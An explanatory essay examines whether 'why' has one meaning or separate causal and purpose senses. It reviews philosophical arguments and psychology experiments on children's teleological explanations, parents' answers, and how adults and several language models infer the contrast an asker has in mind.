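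The joining test also can't reliably separate the first hypothesis from the second, because context-dependent words can fail it too. Jane Smith may be rich by world standards and Bill Gates rich even for an American, but in "Jane Smith and Bill Gates are rich", one standard seems to apply to both. Nobody concludes from this that "rich" has a separate dictionary meaning for every standard.

Shaheen answers that if context picked out a different relation each time, people should also have trouble when one "because" covers two different kinds of grounding, but they don't. One sentence can say that a figure has a shape and is a square because it is a regular quadrilateral, although he thinks the two explanations involve different grounding relations. He accepts that his view makes the same predictions as a theory on which context chooses between exactly two relations, but he prefers his own because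 that theory would treat every word with a few related senses as context-dependent.

Even if Shaheen is right about "because", he has not shown that "why" has a separate meaning, "what for?". "Because the gas is lit" and "because someone wants coffee" both give causes of the kettle's boiling, so both use "because" in his first sense. He notes that people can answer some why-questions with "in order to", but when the answer is about a person's action, they can reword it as "because she wanted to".

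### Purposes as reasons

Skow (2017) says in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation* that "The tide is high because the moon is overhead" conveys, in some sense, the same information as "The reason why the tide is high is that the moon is overhead". He proposes that the reasons why an event happened are its causes and grounds, and that a complete answer to a why-question lists those reasons and nothing else.

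Good answers often seem to contain more than that. Suppose someone drops a rock from a height of one metre and a visitor asks why it hit the ground at 4.4 metres per second. A helpful reply would mention the height and also the law

s = √(2dg),

where s is the speed on impact, d is the height, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. The law is not a cause of the rock's speed. Skow calls it a second-level reason, meaning that it explains why the height is a reason for the speed. It is worth mentioning because it answers the question the visitor would probably ask next. Similarly, "He's sick" is a good response to "Is Caleb coming to the party?", although the answer is "no".

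Lawler (2019), in *Levels of Reasons Why and Answers to Why Questions*, objects that the reply to a follow-up question can be part of the answer to the original one. She borrows an example from Marc Lange, where a mother fails to divide 23 strawberries equally among her three children. On Skow's theory, the complete answer to why she failed is that she has three children and 23 strawberries. Lawler argues that the failure also depends on the fact that 23 is not divisible by three, so a complete answer can include that fact. Caleb's illness is different because whether he is coming is a yes-or-no matter.

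This is a good objection to Skow's list of what an answer may contain, but it barely weakens the third hypothesis, because "why" could still have one meaning if a why-question were a request for reasons together with whatever connects them to the fact.

Purposes are a bigger problem. According to Pincock (2017), the final chapter of Skow's 2016 book, *Reasons Why*, covers teleological reasons and reasons for intentional action. Väyrynen (2019), in *Reasons Why in Normative Explanation*, reports that Skow thinks "because" and "reason why" are ambiguous, with one meaning that reports someone's reasons for acting and another that does not. So although Skow has a single theory of causes and grounds, he does not hold that all talk of reasons has one meaning.

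Van Fraassen's example of getting up early shows why someone might want "why" to have two meanings. If every cause is a reason, he would be wrong to say that he had no real reason for getting up, because the milkman's clatter was a cause. A defender of one meaning could reply that context limits which reasons count, just as "there's no beer" usually means that there is none in the house, but this reply returns to the second hypothesis.

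McHugh (2024), in *On the Nature of Reasons*, tries to keep a single account of reasons why. He proposes that R is a reason why P if "P because R" is true and, optionally, the relevant person believes that it is. In his example, Samara goes to a bakery for a croissant, but the baker has been sick and made none, so she orders a muffin. McHugh judges that "Samara's reason for ordering a muffin was that the baker was sick" is false, since she didn't know about the sickness. "The reason Samara ordered a muffin was that the baker was sick" sounds better, though still not quite right. The optional belief condition explains the difference, and also why we don't talk about a volcano's reason for erupting.

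However, an ingredient that speakers can include or leave out looks a lot like a second sense. McHugh's formula also doesn't directly fit one of his own examples, the chicken whose reason for crossing the road was to reach the other side. "It crossed because to reach the other side" is ungrammatical, so the purpose has to be restated as a wish, as in "It crossed because it wanted to reach the other side."

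*Explaining Reasons* (Finlay 2012) also argues that "reason" has a single meaning, "explanation why". On this account, a reason for doing something is an explanation of why doing it would be good in some way. The fact being explained can therefore differ while the meaning of "reason" stays the same. The pleasure of a cup of coffee explains why boiling the water would be good, whereas the flame explains why the water is boiling.

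### "How come" and "what for"

English speakers can often avoid the ambiguity by asking "how come?" or "what for?", the pair that Mayr used when he discussed his warbler. The philosopher Daniel Dennett treats "why" as ambiguous between the two in his 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*. Someone who asks "Why are you handing me your camera?" wants to know what for, while someone who asks why ice floats wants to know how come. Dennett argues that evolution began with processes that had only a "how come" and eventually produced things that also have a "what for".

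In everyday English, "how come" and "what for" overlap. "How come you're handing me your camera?" can naturally be answered with a purpose, "So that you can take our picture." A child may answer "What are you crying for?" with only a cause, "Because I fell over." "What for" is still the narrower phrase, since "What does ice float for?" sounds odd to anyone who thinks ice has no purpose in floating.

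German speakers use *wozu* to ask for a purpose, but *warum* is about as general as "why". You can answer *Warum lernst du Deutsch?* ("Why are you learning German?") by mentioning a German grandmother or a plan to work in Berlin. Russian speakers use *zachem* to ask for a purpose and, more naturally, *pochemu* to ask for a cause. *Zachem derevyam listya?* means "What do trees need leaves for?" But *pochemu* does not exclude purposes altogether, because people can answer it by saying what somebody wanted.

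Such pairs show that speakers can tell purposes from causes and find the difference useful enough to have a separate word for purposes, but they do not show that English "why" has two meanings. French has *maître* for a male teacher and *maîtresse* for a female one, yet English "teacher" still has a single meaning. One language may have two words where another has one general word, or it may have a general word alongside a narrower one, as German does with *warum* and *wozu*.

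Shaheen is cautious about evidence from translation for a similar reason. Dutch has two words for "because", *omdat* and *doordat*, and in many of his examples of grounding only *omdat* is acceptable. He finds this intriguing but thinks more detailed evidence from native speakers is needed to settle anything about "because".

Having one word does not prove that there is only one meaning, either. English uses related words for a reason and for reasoning, while German uses the unrelated words *Grund* and *Vernunft*. McHugh suspects that some philosophers treat the two as one concept only because they work in languages like English.

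### What a listener would get wrong

If "why" has several dictionary meanings, a listener can pick the wrong one, as someone might think of a river on hearing "bank". Misunderstandings should then mostly be swaps between a few fixed meanings. A child might also learn one meaning before another, and would misunderstand questions that use the unlearned meaning, however clear the situation was.

If "why" has one general meaning that context narrows, mistakes should come from wrong beliefs about the situation or the person asking. The son might not know that his father has been rewiring the house, and telling him would correct the mistake. Listeners should also make mistakes within a single reading. After Hanson's road accident, someone might tell the physician about the brakes when she wanted to know about the haemorrhage. Both are causes, so we would not expect this mistake if "why" had only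 two meanings, one for causes and one for purposes.

If "why" simply asks for reasons, a listener who gives a cause when the asker wanted a purpose has understood the question and answered part of it, so the asker should be willing to say "yes, but what else?" Real misunderstandings would be about which fact needs explaining. Skow gives an example in *What are we asking when we ask why?* (Oxford University Press). A parent tells a child that the lights came on because the parent flipped the switch, and the child asks "Why?" The child may want to know why the parent flipped it, or why flipping it made the lights come on. "Why" can mean the same thing in both questions, but a parent who explains the wiring may have answered the wrong one.

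All three hypotheses allow context to affect how people answer, so evidence that it does would not decide between them. Asking people whether the son answered his father's question at all would be more useful. The third hypothesis implies that he did, though unhelpfully, while the other two imply that his reply was true but answered a question his father had not asked.

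## Experiments on which question people hear in "why"

Psychologists have studied what listeners think a person wants to know when asking "why". In 2020, Joo and colleagues showed 100 American adults twelve why-questions and asked what the person asking each one "really wanted to know". Four questions were about animals, four about artifacts, such as a baking tool full of holes, and four about non-living natural things, such as pointy rocks. For "Why does the mononykus have such a long tail?", a question about a small feathered dinosaur, participants chose between "How did the mononykus' tail become long?" and "What is the purpose of the mononykus' long tail?"

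Participants mostly agreed on what the asker wanted to know, even though they were given only the question. They thought the asker wanted a purpose in 86% of answers about animals and 95% of answers about artifacts. For non-living things, they chose the "how" question 87% of the time.

In another of the experiments, a different group of 100 adults saw a picture of each thing with the same two narrower questions, but no why-question. They picked which of the two they would rather have answered.

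| Subject | Thought the asker wanted a purpose | Would rather learn the purpose themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 86% | 75% |
| Artifacts | 95% | 92% |
| Non-living natural things | 13% | 20% |

When adults are given ready-made explanations, their preferences follow the same pattern. They prefer purposes for animals and artifacts, and causes for rocks. Joo and colleagues suggest that people may like an explanation because it answers the question they already cared about, rather than because they think it is better.

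This is possible, but the matching patterns don't show which came first. Most adults believe pointy rocks have no purpose, so they have good reason to assume nobody is asking for one. That belief alone could account for how they read the question, what they want to know and which explanation they prefer. A better test is to change the question's wording and see whether people's preferences change with it, as the same researchers did in a 2022 paper.

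### Guessing the question from the answer

Joo and colleagues also reversed the task, giving participants answers and asking for the questions, as on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. For practice, participants read a sentence saying where a book was and had to come up with something like "Where is the book?" Then 100 adults each read twelve explanations, six citing a purpose and six a cause, and wrote a question that might have led to each. They could not use the word "why".

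People tended to write purpose questions for the purpose explanations and "how" questions for the causal ones, but the tendency was weaker than in the first experiment. The researchers scored each purpose question 1, each "how" question −1 and anything else 0, so a participant's total for six explanations could range from −6 to 6. The average total was 1.42 for purpose explanations and −1.74 for causal ones, so participants wrote, on average, fewer than two more questions of the expected kind than of the opposite kind.

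The key-word scoring may partly explain this result. Any question containing "how" counted as a "how" question, so "How does a long tail help the animal?" would apparently have counted against the researchers' prediction even though it asks about a purpose. The task also let people write whatever they liked, while the first experiment gave them only two options, which may explain some of the strong agreement there.

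### "How" as process and "how" as origin

The first experiment also had no option for process. In the examples that Joo and colleagues print, the alternative to purpose is how the tail *became* long, how the rocks *became* pointy or how the holes in the baking tool *formed*, all of which are questions about origin. A participant who thought the asker wanted to know how a long tail works had no way to say so. The 86% therefore shows that people expected a question about purpose more than one about origin, but it does not compare purpose with process.

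This hardly matters for some of the items. A pointy rock doesn't work in any particular way, and the holes in the baking tool work by hooking onto small parts of a hot oven rack, which is also their purpose. It would matter much more for things that happen, such as a bird singing or a heart beating, because you can say plenty about the process without mentioning a purpose.

The two options also overlap. A biologist could answer "How did the tail become long?" by saying that ancestors with longer tails kept their balance better when they ran, and balance would also answer the other option, which is about the tail's purpose.

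The causal explanations in the quiz-show task, which Joo and colleagues adapted from Kelemen's study of pointy rocks, are even odder. The one for the mononykus is that its tail is long because the animal had big feathers sticking out at the back. Joo and colleagues classified this in 2021 as an explanation of origin, because the feathers first grew large and then stuck out. It can be read at least as naturally as a description of what the long tail consists of, which would make it a ground in Shaheen's sense. Either way, the explanation is weak, and an adult who prefers the one about balance may just be choosing the better of two answers.

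The 2021 paper tested whether people care about the difference between process and origin. In the first experiment, 100 adults watched twelve short animations, including one of an owl twisting its neck almost all the way round. They were asked whether they would rather know "How does this twisting process work?" or "How did its neck come to exist?" They preferred to know how the thing works for animals, artifacts and non-living things. In the second experiment, another 100 adults judged which of two explanations was more informative. One was that the bones in the owl's neck have large openings, in which the veins and arteries can slide without breaking. The other was that these openings enlarged as the bones grew, and the veins and arteries then grew through them. People again preferred the explanation of how the thing works.

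These comparisons favour process more than they should. One question about the owl is about the twisting and the other is about the neck, so their answers would explain different things. Anyone who has just watched an owl turn its head is likely to be curious about the turning. The second experiment has a milder form of the same problem, since only the process explanation mentions twisting.

Even so, the distinction may resolve a disagreement between earlier studies about whether people prefer mechanisms or purposes. Joo and colleagues noticed that the studies that found a preference for mechanisms tended to use process explanations, such as a pump pushing cooling liquid through the pipes of a refrigerator. Those that found a preference for purposes tended to use origin explanations, like the one about the feathers. People might therefore prefer process to purpose, and purpose to origin.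 Neither of the 2021 experiments included a purpose explanation, so they could not test this directly.

### What parents answer

Parents hear ambiguous why-questions every day, and they don't answer them the way Joo's results would suggest. Kelemen and colleagues studied 48 families of Mexican descent in California. Researchers phoned the mothers every two or three days for about two weeks and asked what questions their children had asked and how the family had answered.

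When a child's question could have been about either cause or purpose, parents mostly gave a cause. For artifacts, 57% of their responses cited a cause and 18% a purpose. The figures were 68% and 20% for living things, 59% and 26% for people's behaviour, and 55% and 31% for non-living nature. The remaining responses did not explain anything. Parents cited purposes most often for non-living nature, where Joo's participants least expected anyone to want one.

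The contrast is sharpest for artifacts. Adults in the experiment took "why" questions about artifacts as requests for their purpose 95% of the time, but parents who were asked such questions gave a purpose less than a fifth of the time.

Part of the reason is probably that the children asked about different things. Joo's items concerned a lasting feature of a kind of object, such as the holes in a baking tool. The children also asked "Why is my daddy's car white?" and why a video tape didn't run out. One asked why the milk had changed colour, a question it is hard to think of a purpose to answer, and was told that the cereal had chocolate in it.

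The coding also matters because "causal" covered any earlier event, state or mechanism, including process, origin and some of people's reasons for acting. When asked why she worked, one mother said it was so that she could make money and because she liked to. The researchers counted the first reason as a purpose and the second as a cause. They had also told the mothers at the start that the study was about children's questions on "why things happen" and "how things work", which may have made causal answers easier to remember.

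A parent's answer is also imperfect evidence of what the parent thought the child was asking. Three parents said their children asked about darkness when they did not want to go to bed or stop playing outside, and these questions got answers like "Because we have to sleep." One mother, asked why it rains, replied that the little birds want to bathe, which the researchers attributed to her not knowing the answer. Some other parents seem to have believed the purposes they gave, and a few mentioned religion.

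Parents generally gave the kind of explanation children asked for when the wording was clear. They answered all seven of the children's unambiguous questions about purpose, most of the form "What is X for?", with a purpose. When children asked unambiguous questions about causes, such as "How does the radio work?", parents gave causes in 63% of responses and purposes in only 6%.

Mothers' memories might have distorted these results, so Kelemen and colleagues checked them against transcripts of a boy called Abe. His father, Stanley Kuczaj, had recorded him at home every week from the age of three to five. Abe asked 454 relevant questions, 68% of them ambiguous. His parents also preferred causes, answering his ambiguous questions about artifacts with a cause 52% of the time and a purpose 21% of the time. For people's behaviour the gap was narrower, at 37% and 24%. Abe also got no explanation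 much more often than the mothers had reported for their own children, which suggests that the mothers tended to leave out unanswered questions. The transcripts cover only one boy, but his family was of a different ethnic background from the mothers' families.

### When the background or the task changes

Context also affects the explanations people come up with themselves. Chin-Parker and Bradner (2010), in *Background shifts affect explanatory style*, had participants watch a video clip and then explain what they had seen. They reported that changing the background to the series of events changed how often participants explained it by function or by mechanism.

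Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations*, point out that changing the background in Chin-Parker and Bradner's experiment also changed what participants knew, for instance whether an outcome was accidental or intended. Someone who learns that an outcome was an accident has less reason to think it had a purpose. Participants' explanations could therefore have changed because their beliefs about the events changed, even if they understood the question in the same way. They were also asked broadly to explain the clip, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about "why". When participants were asked to judge explanations, the background made no difference, but they had already written their own explanations and chosen between others.

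An earlier explanation can have a similar effect. Lombrozo and Gwynne (2014), in *Explanation and inference*, gave people an example explanation that was either mechanistic or functional, then asked them for explanations of their own. For features of living things, 41% of explanations were purely functional after a mechanistic example, compared with 58% after a functional one. For artifacts, the share rose from 60% to 72%. After either example, purely functional explanations were more common for artifacts than for living things.

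Vasilyeva and colleagues tested whether the listener's purposes matter when everybody has the same facts. A vet diagnosing a kangaroo may want to know how its large tail develops, while a biologist studying adaptation may want to know that the tail helps the animal balance. In their first experiment, 412 adults read about sixteen invented organisms and artifacts. One was the glenta, an ocean microorganism whose light sensors make it rise to the surface during the day, where it replenishes its oxygen. Participants rated explanations of why a particular glenta rises from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good). Some explanations cited the light sensors and others the oxygen.

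After each rating, most participants also had to predict whether a hidden organism rises too, and they knew in advance what kind of hint they would get. Those expecting a hint about the organism's inner workings rated mechanistic explanations higher on average than those expecting a hint about its needs (7.44 against 6.64), and purpose explanations lower (6.57 against 7.49).

A second experiment, with 496 new participants, stated the contrast in the question. This ruled out the possibility that the second job had produced the difference by changing the contrast class, the alternatives people imagined. One question was why a new type of refrigerator gets colder when food is about to spoil, as opposed to not getting colder. The mechanistic answer was that a sensor lowers the temperature, and the purpose answer was that this keeps the food fresh longer. Participants imagined they were assisting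 a museum director and were given one of three tasks or none.

| Task at the museum | Rating of mechanistic explanations | Rating of purpose explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what produces each feature | 7.29 | 6.90 |
| Find out what each feature is for | 6.19 | 7.52 |
| Group similar things together | 7.38 | 7.23 |
| No task | 6.95 | 7.03 |

The task changed the ratings even though the topic, the contrast and the available facts stayed the same. This supports van Fraassen's view that a why-question has a relevance relation as well as a contrast class. The clearest effect in the table is that people looking for functions rated the mechanistic explanations lower. People looking for causes rated those explanations no higher than people grouping things did.

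The effects were small, and the exclusion rate was high because another 317 people failed a memory test. Even the lowest average in the table, 6.19, is well above the middle of the scale, so participants thought both kinds of explanation were fairly good whatever their task. This counts slightly against the idea that context picks one dictionary meaning of "why", since an answer to the wrong question should get a low rating. But participants saw only one explanation at a time, and they may have interpreted each question to fit it.

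The museum task also merges process and origin. The instructions for the first task were to work out how things "do certain things, or come to have certain characteristics". The explanations people rated, like the one about the sensor, were mainly about process. "Mechanistic" therefore means something different here from "how" in the mononykus questions, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

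In a third experiment, about 100 of the 246 participants played a guessing game and learned from feedback whether causes or functions gave more useful hints. Those who learned that causes were more useful gave mechanistic explanations an average rating of 7.97, while those who learned that functions were more useful rated them at 6.78. Both groups rated purpose explanations about the same. About 100 other participants played a shopping game that drew their attention to causes or functions without teaching them which was more useful, and this had no measurable effect on their ratings. These results fit the idea that people value explanations that will help them later, though the difference between the two games' effects was not statistically clear.

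### Which alternative people have in mind

People in the museum experiment were told what the alternative was, but in conversation they usually have to guess it. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how people make this guess, using five stories with three versions each. In one, Sally opens a window and somebody asks why. About 50 American adults read the stories and picked which of three alternatives the asker had in mind, such as Sally turning on the air conditioning instead.

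Three other groups of about 50 read the same stories, and each group answered a different question:

- What could happen next? (This group did not know what Sally did.)
- Which alternative is closest to what happened?
- What could have happened instead?

The researchers then checked how well each group's answers predicted the foils that the first group had chosen. Answers about what could have happened instead accounted for 67% of the variation in how often people chose each foil. Closeness accounted for 37%, and expectations about what would happen next for 33%.

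In one version of the story, what a reader expects beforehand can differ from what they expect in hindsight. Frank would like the room to be cooler, and the air conditioning would help more than the window. Before anything happens, a reader might expect Frank to act. Once Sally has opened the window, the reader knows she was willing to do something about the heat and naturally wonders why she chose the window over the air conditioning.

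Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that listeners work out what the asker finds surprising after the event. That is plausible, but asking what could have happened instead is very close to asking for a foil. Some of the 67% may only reflect two groups giving similar answers to similar questions. The participants also chose from a ready-made list, so the experiment doesn't show which foils they would have thought of themselves.

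All the questions were about what somebody did, and the options varied the foil without separating purpose from process. A listener who correctly guesses that the asker is comparing the window with the air conditioning could still answer that Sally wanted to save electricity, or that the air conditioning switch was out of reach. The experiment does not show which answer the asker would want.

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same tasks to four language models, running each item 50 times, and compared the foil each model chose most often with the one people chose most often. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with people on 12 of the 15 stories, GPT-5.2 on 10, Mistral-7B on 6 and Qwen2.5-7B on 5, which is what guessing would achieve on average. As with people, GPT-5.2's and Llama's answers about what could have happened instead best predicted the foils they chose, but the link was much weaker, with R-squared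 values of .37 and .31. In a stricter analysis of individual choices, none of a model's other answers predicted its foils better than treating all three options as equally likely.

The models had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't reason in writing, and all four are old by the standards of late 2026. Besch and Gerstenberg advise people who ask a chatbot a why-question to state the foil. For example, if someone asks why Sally opened the window rather than turning on the air conditioning, the chatbot doesn't have to guess the foil.

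## Experiments that change the wording, and what they show about belief in purpose

When asked why rocks are pointy, many children choose an answer that gives a purpose, which adults rarely expect. The children may believe that rocks have purposes, or they may think the question is about what the points are good for. The psychologist Deborah Kelemen has argued for the first explanation since the 1990s. Her critics have tested the second by rewording the question.

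### Kelemen's claim

Adults who see an unfamiliar artifact usually ask what it is for, as Kelemen (1999) observes in *Function, goals and intention*. She thinks young children take the same attitude to nearly everything. Babies understand early on that people use objects to reach goals, and they grow up among things made for use, such as spoons and nappies. When older children don't know how a mountain or a cloud formed, they treat it as if it were an artifact too. Kelemen calls this tendency "promiscuous teleology". Frank Keil argued instead that even young children attribute purposes mostly to artifacts and living things.

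Kelemen first tested her claim by asking four- and five-year-olds what various things were "for". She told them they could say that a thing wasn't for anything, but they named a purpose for almost everything. *Intuitions About Origins* (Kelemen and DiYanni, 2005) quotes some of the answers: mountains were "for climbing", clouds "for raining" and lions "for to go in the zoo". Adults mostly limited purposes to artifacts and to body parts such as ears.

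Lions do go in zoos, so a child might say this without believing that zoos are the reason lions exist. Kelemen therefore had children listen to two characters disagree. One said that a tiger is made for something, such as walking and being seen at a zoo. The other said that these are just things a tiger can do. Most of the children agreed with the first character. Halls, Ainsworth and Oliver (2018), in *Young children's impressionable use of teleology*, read the averages off Kelemen's graph as about 85% for artifacts, 80% for living things and 75% for non-living natural objects. These answers are hard to dismiss as a misunderstanding, since the children could have agreed with the second character. But Halls and colleagues point out that Kelemen's work with preschoolers covered only two natural objects.

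In Keil's earlier study of green plants and emeralds, by contrast, second graders preferred the purpose statement for plants and the physical one for emeralds. Kelemen blamed the phrase "helps there be more of them" in the purpose statement. People usually talk about helping living things, not stones, so a child might have rejected the statement about emeralds because it sounded odd. In her study of pointy rocks, Kelemen used "so that" instead, which suits a stone as well as an animal.

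In the rock study, 16 children from each of three school grades and 16 undergraduates saw pictures of prehistoric animals and four non-living things: a pointy rock, a still pond, a grainy sand dune and a green stone. An experimenter asked the children why each thing was the way it was, offered a physical answer and a purpose, and asked which made more sense. The undergraduates did the same task on paper. In a second study, new participants first heard how water vapour rises, cools and collects into clouds, and the experimenter asked them to think like scientists. The table shows how often people chose the purpose for the non-living things.

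| Group | First study | Second study, after the cloud lesson |
|---|---|---|
| First grade (about 7 years old) | 71% | 68% |
| Second grade (about 8) | 75% | 72% |
| Fourth grade (about 10) | 57% | 44% |
| Adults | 11% | 11% |

The lesson made no statistically significant difference, which Kelemen took as evidence that the children were not just treating the task as a storytelling game.

Guessing would lead to the purpose half the time, and the two younger groups picked it only modestly more often than that. In the first study, 13 of the 16 first graders chose a purpose for at least two of the four things, and about 11 would have done so by guessing. The difference between children and adults is much larger.

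The physical answers were also unappealing. "Bits of stuff piled up on top of one another for a long time" could describe a round rock as easily as a pointy one. Halls and colleagues object that a child choosing between two ready-made answers may only be picking the one they dislike less.

Kelemen considered a weak and a strong interpretation. The weak interpretation is that children who lack an explanation fall back on purposes when asked certain kinds of question, but otherwise think of rocks as ordinary physical objects. The strong interpretation is that they believe an unspecified designer made natural things for a purpose.

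### "What is rain for?" and "Why is there rain?"

Kelemen used "why" in her questions about rocks, but she asked preschoolers what things were "for". The question "What is rain for?" implies that rain has a purpose, so a child who wants to be helpful will try to name one.

To measure the effect of this wording, Halls and colleagues interviewed 66 children aged five to eight at an English primary school about ten natural phenomena. Each child answered five questions of the form "What is X for?" and five of the form "Why is there X?", with a drawing game in between. Half the children got the "for" questions first. The researchers sorted the answers by whether they gave a purpose, a cause (correct or not), or neither.

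The "for" questions produced 264 purposes and 26 causes, while the "why" questions produced 193 purposes and 105 causes. Halls and colleagues report these results as 92.1% and 68.2% purpose answers, but those percentages count the 72 answers that gave neither a purpose nor a cause as purposes. Without those answers, the figures are 91% and 65%.

The children gave four times as many causes when the question didn't contain "for". But about two thirds of the classifiable answers to "Why is there X?" named a purpose.

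"Why is there X?" is not neutral either. Someone who asks "Why is there a ladder here?" probably wants to know what somebody is using it for. Halls and colleagues avoided questions such as "How are rocks formed?" because they thought these would lead children towards causes. Including some would have shown how far wording can shift answers towards causes.

The topic mattered even more than the wording. The next table covers only the "why" questions. Its last column gives the share of purpose answers that Halls and colleagues counted as "design", a category explained below.

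| Topic | Answers giving a purpose | Purposes counted as design |
|---|---|---|
| Waterfalls | 88% | 32% |
| Night | 82% | 15% |
| Day | 74% | 4% |
| Light | 73% | 13% |
| Darkness | 69% | 20% |
| Snow | 68% | 27% |
| Rain | 63% | 53% |
| Waves | 50% | 44% |
| Storms | 32% | 100% |
| Rainbows | 25% | 43% |

Each row is based on between 18 and 38 classifiable answers, so small differences mean little. Halls and colleagues concluded from the large differences that children have scattered ideas about particular phenomena and don't apply a general theory that nature has purposes. But Kelemen also expects children to explain things by purpose less often when they know a cause. Her account would predict the same pattern if the children had heard that rainbows come from sun and rain but not how waterfalls form. The study did not measure what the children knew.

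The list leaves out rocks because twelve children in a pilot study struggled to give any answer to "Why are there rocks?" This is a slight problem for the strong version of Kelemen's claim, because children who believed that rocks were for something should have found it easy to say what. Perhaps they choose a purpose for a rock mainly when an experimenter suggests one.

### Uses and designs

The psychologists bethany ojalehto, Sandra Waxman and Douglas Medin suggested in 2013 that children who give purposes may only be describing how things relate to people and other living things. A child who says that snow is for snowballs would then be reporting what people do with snow. Halls and colleagues tested this by sorting the 457 purpose answers from both kinds of question. They found that 324 (71%) named a use or an effect on people and 133 (29%) named a design.

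The coders sorted the children's answers by grammar. "Rain is for watering the grass" counted as design because the rain acts on the grass. "Snow is for making snowmen" counted as a use because a person makes the snowmen. Sorting by grammar is a reasonable way to get two coders to agree, but it is weak evidence of what a child believes. A child who thinks God sends snow for children to play in could easily say that snow is for making snowmen, and a gardener who doesn't believe in a designer could say that rain is for watering the grass. All eight purposes that children gave for storms counted as design, possibly because people can do little with a storm.

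With that caution, the two tables of results for the "why" questions imply that about 53 of the roughly 300 classifiable answers described a design. That is fewer than one in five, compared with 65% for purposes of any kind.

The answers that named a use could still reflect a belief in purpose. "So people can play in it" is a reasonable answer to "What is rain for?", but as an answer to "Why is there rain?" it makes people's play the reason rain exists. A scientist would call that false, but a five-year-old may not have chosen the words carefully enough to mean it.

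Adults also accept purposes without treating them as causes. In a series of experiments with 880 participants, Joo, Yousif and Keil (2022, *Understanding “Why”*) found that adults' preferences among answers could be explained by how they interpreted "why", without assuming that they held unscientific beliefs. As a strict test, the researchers used purpose answers that were explicitly non-causal. Participants endorsed even these answers when the answers addressed a relevant question about what something was for. This fits the wind-chime experiment, where an object could be for something that did not explain its features.

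A count of purpose answers will therefore overestimate how many people hold false beliefs about origins, though it is less clear by how much in children. Adults rarely choose purposes for rocks, so their tolerance of non-causal answers shows only what a seven-year-old could have meant by a purpose answer.

In *Using dialogic interventions to decrease children's use of inappropriate teleological explanations*, Halls, Ainsworth and Oliver held four 15-minute discussions with small groups of five- to seven-year-olds. The children looked at cartoons about clouds, rain, rainbows and waves and debated which statements were good scientific explanations and which were "silly". If a child said it was good that plants get water, the researcher might agree but ask whether this helped to explain why rain happens. Afterwards, the children accepted fewer explanations based on purpose than before, even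 for things they had not discussed, such as snow and wind.

Kelemen's cloud lesson had no such effect. It taught children how one thing forms, whereas the discussions taught them what kind of answer a scientific why-question calls for. We would expect roughly this difference if part of the difficulty lay in understanding the question. The comparison is imperfect, however, because Kelemen gave one short lesson and Halls's team gave four. The control group also had no lessons, and the children in the discussions had practised calling purposes silly. Some of them may have learned which answers the researcher wanted without changing their minds about snow.

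### Answers under time pressure

Kelemen thinks that the tendency survives into adulthood and that educated adults learn to hold it back. If so, adults in a hurry should accept more explanations that appeal to purpose. In 2009 she and Evelyn Rosset showed undergraduates statements and asked whether each was a good explanation of why something happens. Some students had 3.2 seconds per statement, some had 5 seconds and others had no limit. Those in a hurry accepted more scientifically unwarranted explanations that appealed to purpose, but made no more mistakes on the control statements.

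Kelemen, Rottman and Seston then tried the method on physical scientists, who reject such explanations in their work, in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013). Time pressure raised acceptance of unwarranted purposes by 14 percentage points and errors on control statements by only 3. They concluded that explaining things by purpose is a "cognitive default". An ambiguous "why" is less likely to explain this result than those of the studies of children, because the statements themselves say that one thing happens for the sake of another.

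Roberts, Handley and Polito (2022), in *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?*, questioned whether the method can reveal hidden beliefs. They asked 273 people online and 250 Australian students to judge 98 statements true or false, either at their own pace or within 3.2 seconds. One unwarranted purpose was "The Earth has a moon in order to control the tides". The controls included plainly false statements, such as that pebbles have rounded edges because they are little, or that houses have doorbells in order to make dogs bark. These are the shares that people accepted:

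| Statements | No time limit | 3.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Unwarranted purposes, online group | 38% | 55% |
| Plainly false statements, online group | 5% | 14% |
| Unwarranted purposes, students | 39% | 60% |
| Plainly false statements, students | 5% | 15% |

Time pressure raised acceptance of purposes by more percentage points than acceptance of plainly false statements. But people varied much more in how many purposes they accepted, and relative to that variation, the effect was larger for the false statements. In the online group it was 1.03 standard deviations for the false statements and 0.79 for the purposes, and among the students it was 1.48 and 0.96. The effect on the odds was also larger for the false statements, as time pressure roughly tripled the odds of accepting one and roughly doubled the odds of accepting a purpose.

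Time pressure seems to make people accept false statements in general, including ones that don't involve purpose, such as "pebbles are round because they are small". Accepting a purpose-based explanation under time pressure therefore can't show that people have a hidden belief in purposes.

Reaction times also provide no evidence that people have to overcome an impulse to accept a purpose. If they did, they should be slower to reject a purpose than to accept one. When there was no time limit, the online group took about 4.5 seconds to reject an unwarranted purpose and 4.4 seconds to accept one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The students showed no significant difference either.

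One problem that Roberts and colleagues found works in Kelemen's favour. Following earlier studies, they excluded people who made too many mistakes on the control items or ran out of time too often. Among the students, this removed 76 of the 125 people in the speeded group but only 6 of the 125 in the unspeeded group. The excluded people tended to do worse on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers, and people who do badly on that test accept more purpose-based explanations. The exclusions may therefore have made the effect of time pressure look smaller than it was.

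Roberts and colleagues do not rule out that adults tend to believe in purposes. With no time limit, people in both groups still accepted nearly 40% of the unwarranted purposes, but only 5% of the plain falsehoods. Part of the reason may be that the moon does affect the tides. Doorbells also make dogs bark, but the difference may be that everyone knows what doorbells are for, while many people know no other explanation of why the Earth has a moon.

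### What wording does not explain

Kelemen and DiYanni have a good reply to the objection about wording. They accept that "why" can ask for a cause or a purpose, but say that how listeners interpret it depends on how they think of the thing being asked about. If adults don't hear a question about purpose in "Why are rocks pointy?" because they think rocks have none, then children who do hear one must at least find it possible that rocks have purposes. On this argument, the child's misreading of the question is evidence of a belief in purpose.

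It seems unlikely that children misread the question because they learned from adults that "why" usually asks for a purpose, since Kelemen and colleagues found that parents mostly answered their children's ambiguous questions with causes. A better explanation is that a seven-year-old knows a lot about what people do with snow and very little about how it forms, so she answers the question she can, which requires no belief about why snow exists.

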